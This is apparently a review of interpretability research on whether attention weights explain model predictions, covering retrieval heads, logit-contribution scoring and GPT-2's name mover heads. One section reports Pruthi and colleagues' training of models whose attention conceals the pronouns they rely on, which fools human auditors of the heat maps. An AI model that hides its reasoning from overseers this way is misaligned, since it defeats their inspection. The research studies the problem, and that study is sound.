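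The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance, using eight models trained from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a lot between runs, so Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights are less striking there. On short film reviews (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable.

For the third test, they took the weights from the trained BiLSTM and built them into a much simpler network that processes each word without context. For the fourth, they trained an "adversary", a complete model, to match the original's predictions while attending elsewhere, using one set of parameters for the whole dataset. The table gives F1 scores, including those of the simple network with an adversary's weights.

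| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | .775 | .938 | .831 | .902 |
| BiLSTM, equal | .706 | .899 | .822 | .879 |
| Simple network, equal | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Simple network, learned by itself | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Simple network, from the BiLSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Simple network, from the adversary | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

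The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words matter to the task. It is less clear whether this shows that the BiLSTM relied on that information, since the test used a different model.

The IMDB adversary's results support both sides. Its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, although its attention diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum of about 0.693. But the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below the 0.863 it scored with equal weights. So a BiLSTM can classify reviews accurately with attention that is a very poor guide to which words matter, but ordinary training did not produce attention like that. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the first point, concluding that such alternatives exist for some tasks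 and that anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights should hesitate.

### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also thought that weights no model produces were weak evidence. They trained models to withhold attention from words the models needed, by adding a penalty to the training objective:

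$$-\lambda \log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here *I* is the set of words to hide, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that grows as more attention goes to those words.

In one task, a model had to identify a person's gender from a biography. The researchers had assigned the labels from the pronouns alone, so a model could get every answer right by using only the pronouns. A BiLSTM trained without pronouns reached 63.3% accuracy. With pronouns and ordinary training, it reached 100% and placed 96.8% of its attention on them. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, they received less than 0.000001% of the attention, and accuracy was still 100%.

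They repeated this with BERT, a transformer, and blocked the pronouns and the other words from exchanging information, so only a special classification token could attend to both. The pronouns' share of that token's attention, averaged over heads, fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%. Accuracy stayed at 99.9%, compared with 72.8% without the pronouns. Penalizing the highest share in any head worked too, so an auditor checking the heads one by one would also have missed the pronouns.

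Even without a penalty, the result depended on how attention was summarized across heads. When BERT classified physicians as surgeons or non-surgeons, words that indicate gender received 13.9% of the attention on average over heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most. Averaging over heads before looking for important ones could therefore hide that head.

The hidden words still influenced the prediction in at least two ways. The BiLSTM passed their information to neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer, so it still got over 99% of the answers right when the researchers set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero. In the same test, the accuracy of a simpler model with no encoder fell to about 50%. That model had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which compensated for their tiny attention weights. Value-weighted attention might therefore reveal the influence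 of the longer vectors, but not the information passed between hidden states.

The penalty didn't always work so well. When the task was to judge film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, penalizing attention to the review lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, though BERT lost almost nothing. These results show that low attention is poor evidence that a model ignores a word, particularly if whoever trained the model has a reason to conceal that it uses the word. They don't show that ordinary training makes attention misleading in this way, because ordinary training has no such penalty.

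### Plausible to a reader, faithful to the model

Part of the dispute came from two meanings of "explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also distinguished the two and argued that the existence of other explanations doesn't count against one that only has to be plausible.

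A small experiment by Pruthi and colleagues shows how much a model's attention can differ from what it relies on. They showed three graduate students heat maps from models that distinguished surgeons from physicians partly by gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when attention was ordinary and 0% when it was manipulated. They rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

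An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Mohankumar and colleagues found that their LSTM classifier gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation on Yelp reviews, where punctuation made up 11% of the tokens. A reader would find it implausible that a full stop decides a restaurant's rating. But Mohankumar and colleagues consider it possible that the network had stored a summary of the sentence at the full stop, in which case attending there would be a sensible way to retrieve the summary.

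Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgments of an explanation's quality, or even the correct answers, because both bring in expectations about what the model ought to do. Rankings of heads by selection rate or mean attention have the same problem, because the researcher chooses the target token. A high score therefore shows only that a head attends to the token the researcher expected to matter.

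They also point out that each side relies on an assumption. Jain and Wallace's swaps assume that similar outputs on similar inputs imply similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Either assumption could be false. An adversary might reach the same answers through different reasoning, in which case each heat map could be faithful to its own model. Comparing outputs is not enough to determine whether the models reason differently.

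Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, because a single counterexample shows that a method isn't perfectly faithful, and every method probably has one. The answer can vary a great deal. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the effect of interventions in systems that detect fake speech. For the same attention mechanism, the rank correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03) in one of two standard settings and −0.28 (p = 0.35) in the other. The second result is no evidence that attention tracked the effects.

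### A transformer trained on elliptic curves

It is unclear how much of this applies to the heads of a language model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers that encode a whole text. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention, and they doubted that decision flips would be informative for language models, where almost any disturbance might change the predicted word. Later work moved towards changing the heads themselves. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this shift partly to the 2019 dispute.

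The gap between attention and effect is easy to see in small transformers trained on a number theory problem. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained them to classify the rank of an elliptic curve, an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, as 0 or 1. Roughly speaking, a curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The models read the first 128 entries, rescaled, of a sequence computed from the curve. The entry at each prime *p* is a whole number $a_p$, found by counting the curve's solutions modulo *p*, and these numbers determine the entries at composite positions. The models were right about 99% of the time.

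Konda then patched one position at a time, copying its vector from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. The table shows how much of the difference in output this restored, averaged over 200 pairs, next to the attention from one first-layer head.

| Position | Share of the difference restored | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | .034 | below .01 |
| 13 | .031 | .095 |
| 19 | .022 | .029 |
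| 7 | .018 | .069 |
| 47 | .018 | below .01 |
| 11 | below .01 | .101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. Position 11 received the most attention of those listed, but its effect was outside the top ten. Position 13 had both a large effect and high attention. Konda presents this as an instance of what Jain and Wallace found, and adds that attention did reflect the broad pattern. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to composite ones.

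The table describes only one of the 50 models, which has two layers and about 500,000 parameters. The attention comes from one of the first layer's four heads, so information from position 31 may have travelled through the other three, or through another position that the second layer then read. The patching tested positions rather than heads, much as the 2019 studies tested words. All the effects are small, and Konda gives no margin of error for the difference between .034 and .031.

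Position 11 may also matter more than its patching score suggests. Konda found that three of the model's five most informative neurons weight the primes almost exactly in proportion to $\log(p)/p$. This gives 11 about twice the weight of 31, which roughly offsets the wider range of values at 31, so those neurons should depend about equally on the two positions. The patching score averages positive and negative effects, which may have largely cancelled out at position 11.

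## Retrieval heads: counting how often a head's top token is the answer

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used sentences with annotated grammar to measure how often the word a BERT head attended to most was the one grammatically linked to the attending word. This is a top-token rate with the linked word as its target. Some heads scored above 75% on a single relation, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. Clark and colleagues didn't remove these heads to see whether BERT needed them, so a high rate showed that a head's attention followed the grammar, but not that the model used that attention.

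To study how a model retrieves a fact from a long text, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar count to language models in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, and they did remove the heads. Their "retrieval heads" are probably the best-known case in which counting led researchers to heads that a model depends on.

### How the retrieval score works

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. According to one needle, nothing in San Francisco beats eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. Wu and colleagues checked that the models couldn't answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

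Each token of the model's answer gives every head a chance to score. A head scores if the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is the same token that the model is generating. So if the model is writing "Dolores", a head scores if its largest attention weight is on "Dolores" in the needle. It doesn't score if that weight is on "sandwich", or on a "Dolores" elsewhere in the text. The head's retrieval score for the whole test is

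$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens on which head *h* scored. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle gets 0.9.

Wu and colleagues used three needles, each with its own question and haystack. They hid each needle at ten depths and 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, for 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's score over these tests and called it a retrieval head if the average was at least 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed in every model they examined from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero.

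A threshold of 0.1 is far above chance, since a head whose top token was random would hit the right token of a 10,000-token text only about once in 10,000 attempts. Any number of heads can score on the same token, so a near-copy of a head doesn't lower that head's score, as it can with selection rates. But the score depends on the whole model's performance. If the model writes a word that isn't in the needle, no head can score on it, wherever the heads attend.

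Further training changed the scores little. Each original model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of versions adapted to long texts or chat. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in training. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so the correlation could be this low even if two models had the same kinds of heads.

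### Heads that copy only some of the tokens

An average score doesn't show how a head's copying is distributed. Suppose every needle has ten tokens. Head E copies all ten in 30% of the tests and none in the rest. Head F copies the same three tokens in every test. Both have a retrieval score of 0.3.

Wu and colleagues therefore also measured **activation frequency**, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. This is 0.3 for E and 1 for F. In general, for needles of *n* tokens, a head with score *s* has an activation frequency *f* in the range

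$$s\le f\le \min(1,\,ns)$$

so a head that only just passes the threshold of 0.1 on ten-token needles could be active in anything from a tenth of the tests to all of them.

A large gap between the two numbers indicates that a head contributes often but only to part of the answer. Wu and colleagues found heads that copied the whole San Francisco sentence and others that copied only "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". Twelve heads had an activation frequency of 1 in a long-text version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K. The weaker heads were active only for certain tokens and contexts.

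A ranking by average score could easily miss these heads, although the model may need them whenever the right kind of token comes up. The tests are less informative about what that kind is because they use only three hidden sentences, though they vary the text's length and the needle's position widely. A head that specializes in dates or chemical names might never have been tested on them.

### Removing 50 retrieval heads

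To test whether the models needed these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones and ran the needle test again with new needles. As a control, they masked the same number of random heads from outside the retrieval set. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

Masking more heads changed the errors. At first, the models retrieved only part of the needle, for example the sandwich but not Dolores Park, apparently because the weaker heads could still copy that part. With more heads masked, the models produced fluent but made-up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

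The models also sometimes failed without any masking. When they invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, a common attention sink. When they gave a wrong answer from elsewhere in the haystack, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. This part of the evidence shows only that the heads' attention correlates with the kind of error.

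Wu and colleagues also tested one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on questions about recent news articles. GPT-4 had written each question and answer from a paragraph of the article. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Retrieval heads matter for these questions, but much less than for the needle test. Perhaps some answers didn't require exact copying, or the model could guess them from the rest of the article.

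On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, masking either kind of head made little difference when the model answered directly but a large difference when it reasoned step by step, which requires referring back to the question. This suggests that removing retrieval heads doesn't damage everything the model does.

Wu and colleagues don't mention drawing the random control heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, so some of the difference between the two groups could be due to layer. Masking a group also shows only that the model depends on something in the group, not that each of the 50 heads matters, that they are ranked correctly, or that the list includes every important head.

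### A simpler count finds different heads

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a simpler version of the score. The needle was "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters. Bayram recorded each head's top token once per test, at the position where the answer begins. A head scored if that token was anywhere in the needle, even if it didn't match the token being generated, so the score is an ordinary top-token rate with the whole sentence as its target.

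Bayram compared this count with a stricter copy score, computed by supplying the correct answer and measuring the attention from each of its tokens back to the needle. In OLMo-2-7B, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54. The two lists of top heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 47% in OLMo and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. If the lists are equally long, they shared about 64% of their heads in OLMo and 36% in Qwen.

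Masking the heads that the simple count picked nevertheless had a large effect:

| Model | Heads masked | Recall before | Recall without these heads | Recall without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The total collapse in OLMo may overstate the damage, because one wrong character out of five counts as a failure. But disabling random heads made no difference even by this strict standard, so the simple count must have found heads that the model relies on.

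The count may not have found all of them. In a second experiment, Bayram zeroed only some of the dimensions that determine a head's attention, the one-eighth that change most slowly with distance in the text. Doing this to half of the listed heads in Mistral-7B reduced recall by only about 0.2. Doing it to control heads from the same layers, which were supposed to be irrelevant, reduced recall to 0.585. When Bayram listed heads by the stricter copy score instead, recall collapsed completely and the control heads had no effect. The simple count had probably left some of Mistral's important heads in the control group, although this comparison comes from a single run.

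The effect also depended heavily on the number of heads treated. In Qwen2.5-14B, where the simple count listed 101 heads, the same treatment reduced recall by 0.045 when it covered 30% of the list, 0.585 at 50% and 0.975 at 100%. Stopping at 30% would have made the list seem almost useless. The remaining heads can evidently preserve most of the recall until too few are left, so ablating only a few heads may be a poor test of a ranking.

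### Different heads for different tokens

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the original criterion without averaging, listing at each step of the answer the heads whose top token was in the needle and matched the token being generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 met it at least once. The lists for consecutive tokens had a Jaccard index of only 0.28.

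Some of this turnover may come from the criterion itself. If a head's weight on the right token falls from .30 to .28 while another token rises from .28 to .29, the head goes from active to inactive, although its attention to the right token has hardly changed.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model needed the heads that were active at a given step. They ran the model once, noted the active heads, discarded the token, and generated it again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, chosen from a fixed ranking or at random. The needle contained a long random identifier, which the answer had to reproduce exactly. Masking the active heads reduced accuracy by far the most. In texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. Other heads, many of them near the top of the fixed ranking,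 began to copy in response, but not well enough to keep the answer correct.

This experiment supports top-token matching as a way to find the heads that matter to one particular token, but it is less damaging to average scores than Lin and colleagues suggest. Their figures imply that the 100 highest-ranked heads included nearly all the active ones and, by a rougher calculation, that the top 20 included about two thirds. They conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads, because the Jaccard index between the active heads and the list is 0.35 for the top 20 and only 0.12 for the top 100. But the index has to be low when about 13 active heads are compared with a list of 100. If every active head were in the top 100, it would average 12.97/100, or 0.130. The reported figure is 0.124, so nearly all of them must have been there.

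In this model, the average score ranks most of the relevant heads in the top tenth, but a short list of the top-ranked heads misses several that are needed at a typical step. Most of the 238 heads that were ever active must have been active only rarely.

Lin and colleagues also used the heads to choose which passages a model may read before it answers a question. They measured the share of a head's attention that went to the relevant passages, instead of requiring an exact match. With five heads, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right when new heads were chosen at each step, compared with 39.8% for a fixed set and 27.2% for random heads. But the fixed set did better in Llama-3.2-3B (42.8% against 38.4%), and the two methods differed by less than two percentage points in the other three models. With ten heads, Llama-3.1-8B got 28.6% with changing heads and 28.0% with either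 fixed or random ones. It is therefore uncertain whether tracking heads from token to token helps in practice.

### Attention from the question instead of the answer

Both conditions of the retrieval score concern the moment when the model writes the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked at an earlier stage, when the model reads the question. For each head, they added up the attention from each question token to the relevant passages, then averaged over the question:

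$$\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in D^*}A_h(i,j)$$

Here *q* is the set of question tokens, *D\** is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A_h(i,j)$ is head *h*'s attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. To compute this score, a researcher only has to know which passages are relevant. The score requires no exact match and no generation by the model.

Zhang and colleagues computed this score for Llama-3.1-8B on 70 questions about long chat histories. Of the 32 heads with the highest scores, only eight were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score. On the needle test, masking Zhang and colleagues' 32 heads made the model fail almost completely, while masking the 32 retrieval heads hurt performance much less.

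This is surprising because Wu and colleagues designed their criterion for the needle test, while Zhang and colleagues selected their heads on different data. Counting exact matches can therefore miss the heads whose removal does the most damage, even when the answer is a literal copy. The result doesn't contradict the earlier masking tests, which removed at least 50 heads. Bayram's results depended on coverage, so 32 heads may have been too few to show what the retrieval heads do.

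One possible explanation is that some heads first carry information from the needle, or about its location, to the positions of the question, and other heads then use it when the model writes the answer. The retrieval score can only register the second step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their heads work so well.

They had changed both the score and the data, so they also varied each separately. This time they measured how well the attention of 16 heads ranked passages by relevance. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages in the chat histories that each model's heads found.

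| How the heads were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Retrieval score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Attention from the question, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Attention from the question, chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing the score and changing the data both helped, and in Qwen most of the improvement came from the score. However, this comparison only shows which heads are useful for locating relevant passages. These can differ from the heads the model uses, as with Kang and colleagues' object-locating heads.

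### Why exact matching works for copying

In the needle test, the model has to get the answer from the text, and only attention heads can move it from there. Few heads attend to the needle when the model generates the answer, so a list of those that do is likely to include some that move this information. But this doesn't explain why a match between the attended token and the generated token should indicate that a head matters to the prediction.

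Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, derive the conditions under which it is. They start from a head's direct logit contribution, split by source token. For a correct answer *y*, the contribution from position *j* is

$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\;u_y\cdot(v_jW_O)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_jW_O$ is what the head would write at full weight, and $u_y$ is the answer's column of the unembedding matrix.

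Suppose the head is a pure copier, so that reading a token $x_j$ makes it write in that token's own direction, $u_{x_j}$. Suppose also that different tokens have nearly perpendicular directions. Then

$$\phi_j\approx\begin{cases}\alpha_j\,\|u_y\|^2 & \text{if } x_j=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the head also puts most of its attention on one token, its contribution is large when that token is the answer and close to zero when it isn't. The exact match then gives almost the same result as calculating the contribution, and the researcher doesn't have to look at what the head writes.

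Attention weights alone can't confirm that a head is a copier. The masking experiments suggest that enough of the heads on Wu and colleagues' list are copiers, but they don't establish this for any particular head.

The assumption fails when the model has to answer by meaning. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character lives in Paris. A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki", for instance because an earlier head has added the name to the vector at that position. This would contribute to the right answer but wouldn't be counted, because the head's top token is "Eiffel" rather than "Yuki".

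Gema and colleagues found that the average retrieval score of the best head fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark of needle tests with questions of this kind. Some of the drop may come from NoLiMa's short answers, which would repeat only a small part of the needle even if the model copied them. Either way, no head would count as a retrieval head at a threshold of 0.1, even though the model can still answer many of the questions.

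### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues' alternative, LOCOS (short for Logit-Contribution Scoring), uses $\phi_j$ itself. At each step where the model generates a correct answer token, they add up a head's contributions from the needle and subtract what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes on average. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N*, this is

$$\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j\;-\;\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

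They average the result over all such steps in the tests that the model gets mostly right. The subtraction is meant to cancel out heads that favour the answer wherever they attend, perhaps because the answer is a common word.

In an invented example, a head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from a 12-token needle and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens. Scaling the second figure to 12 tokens gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The score is high even though more than nine tenths of the head's contribution comes from outside the needle, because LOCOS measures how concentrated the contribution is in the needle, not what share of it comes from there.

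To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the chosen heads with each head's average query, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on the question. They called this mean ablation, but it changes where the heads read and leaves what they write after reading intact. They measured the damage on 800 new NoLiMa tests with ROUGE-L, which compares the model's answer with the correct one by the longest sequence of words they share, and is 0 when they share nothing. For Qwen3-8B, the results with 50 heads ablated were:

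| How the heads were ranked | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, computed on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, computed on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating just the top five heads by LOCOS lowered it to 0.321, while ablating the top five by the retrieval score on NoLiMa raised it slightly, to 0.428.

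The fourth ranking in the table also uses only attention, although Gema and colleagues present 0.292 as the result of the strongest attention-based baseline. It is a control in which they replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $\alpha_j$ and kept the rest of the calculation. It did much better than either retrieval score, so in this model, more than half of LOCOS's advantage over the exact match on NoLiMa comes from dropping the exact match, and the rest comes from accounting for what the heads write.

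The benefit of including what the heads write varied among the six models tested. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where ablating the top 50 heads left a score of 0.077 with the LOCOS ranking and 0.346 with a ranking by attention alone. The two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention did better at 20 and 50 heads (at 20, the score was 0.118 with attention and 0.369 with LOCOS). LOCOS was more reliable overall, since ablating its top 50 heads severely damaged performance in every model. But these results don't show that a ranking by attention has to fail when the answer isn't a copy, and it didn't fail the way exact matching did.

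### Could the result be circular?

LOCOS selects heads for writing towards the right answer, which could by itself explain why disrupting them makes that answer less likely. Gema and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the right answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. Ablating these heads did no more damage than ablating random heads.

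This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also have a negative score if it attends to the needle but makes the answer less likely. Removing such a head should do no harm. If the control group contains many of these heads, the lack of effect from removing the group is only weak evidence about circularity.

The effects on other tasks are more convincing. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On BABILong, where the model must track objects that characters move around, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Simple arithmetic and questions about well-known facts were almost unaffected. Gema and colleagues hadn't used any of these tasks to select the heads, so the heads seem to matter for using information from a text in general.

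Heads chosen by the original retrieval score still matter in such tasks. On MuSiQue, ablating them hurt performance more than ablating the LOCOS heads in three of the six models, perhaps because multi-step questions involve both copying and inference. Ablating the LOCOS heads also hurt performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, so the two methods don't cleanly separate heads that copy text from heads that use its meaning.

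The random heads are again a flawed control, because they came from the whole model. LOCOS's highest scores in Qwen3-8B are concentrated in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so random heads from those layers would have made a better control. Part of this concentration could come from the method, because measuring direct contributions tends to undervalue early heads.

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS's ranking of individual heads with activation patching in two models. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's output from the original run, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The ten heads with the largest effects were also mostly in late layers, but LOCOS's top ten included only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Several heads in Gemma's first layer had high LOCOS scores but little effect when patched. Later layers may cancel their output, or these heads may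 matter only in combination with others, which patching one head at a time would miss. Gema and colleagues conclude that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group but not necessarily individually.

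## Name mover heads: strong attention with opposite effects

Exact matching works for retrieval because many of the heads that attend to the needle also copy it. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence in the Mary-and-John task. They found that some heads that attend strongly to the right name copy it, while others lower its probability.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

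A person could complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does something similar, using 26 of its 144 heads.

They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. For each head, they took its output on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run. They kept every other head's original output, so the change could reach the logits only along routes that don't pass through another head. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's direct effect. They then searched in the same way for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found.

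The table lists the groups of heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers starting from 0.

| Group | Heads | Where they mainly attend | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
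| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | To the preceding word | Supply the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Replace the name movers if these are removed |

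The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, which is "John" here. These four heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They can do this by passing on which name is repeated or where it first appears. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the name was wrong, to −0.99 when only the position was wrong, and to −3.16 when both were. With both wrong, the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

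The S-inhibition heads can therefore determine which name the model predicts, but a ranking by attention to "Mary" would probably leave them out, because they give the second "John" an average attention of 0.51.

A test on new sentences supports this account. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

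### Two heads that lower the name they attend to

Average attention from the three name movers to the correct name was 0.59. Across 500 examples, the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction that raises its logit (a correlation above 0.81). For these heads, attention weights are a good guide to direct effect.

To check that the three name mover heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

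The two negative name movers also attend to the right name, but patching their direct effect increased the model's preference for it. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of what these heads write and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They therefore do the opposite of copying about as reliably as the name movers copy.

A high selection rate or mean attention for "Mary" would not separate the two groups, but the sign of their direct logit contributions does.

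### Why the negative heads attend to the right name

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text to explain why a trained model would contain heads that oppose its correct answers. They found that the head mostly counteracts other parts of the model that overpredict repeats of an earlier word.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, the right answer is a word that appeared earlier, so the same behaviour lowers the right answer's logit.

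McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. To test what the head writes, they computed the effect of attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. To test what it attends to, they gave the head a query representing a confident prediction of one token. The best-matching key belonged to that same token 95.7% of the time.

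They also tested how much of the head's effect on real text this explains. They removed everything the head does except lowering the logits of strongly predicted tokens that appear earlier in the text, then compared the result with removing the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

*D* is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the model's normal predictions. The share explained was 76.9%, but it was only 45% when measured by absolute changes in the model's loss, and either half of the procedure alone scored above 50% for many other heads. The 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it first looks, but the account still predicts the head's behaviour well beyond the name task.

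The mechanism also makes the attention partly a result of the prediction. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" more when the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream. Across prompts, its attention to the right name could therefore rise with the probability the model assigns to that name, even though the head lowers that probability. A researcher who saw this correlation might easily mistake the head for a major source of the right answer.

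McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may help prevent confident mistakes. It improves predictions on average, but it worsens them on almost as many tokens as it improves them.

### When the copied word is false

The same heads improve accuracy when the word to be copied is wrong. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the true answer to each when the false statement was left out. With the statement included, it ranked the false answer ("Google") above the true one ("Apple") 96% of the time.

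All the heads with large direct effects on the choice between "Apple" (true) and "Google" (false) attended mainly to "Google". The three name movers were among the heads that most strongly favoured "Google". The two negative name movers supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total opposition to it. They added an average of −1.13 and −1.05 to its logit, the lowest values of any heads. Their contributions to the logit for "Apple" were also below the average for their layers, so they helped "Apple" only by reducing the logit for "Google" more.

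Two interventions confirmed that these heads matter. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised that share to about 50%. For the second intervention, Ortu and colleagues changed only two of the 33,264 attention weights on a prompt, though the new weights no longer summed to 1.

Suppose someone tried to stop GPT-2 small from repeating false statements by removing the heads that attend most to the false word. This would remove the heads that copy the word, but also the two heads that do most to prevent copying.

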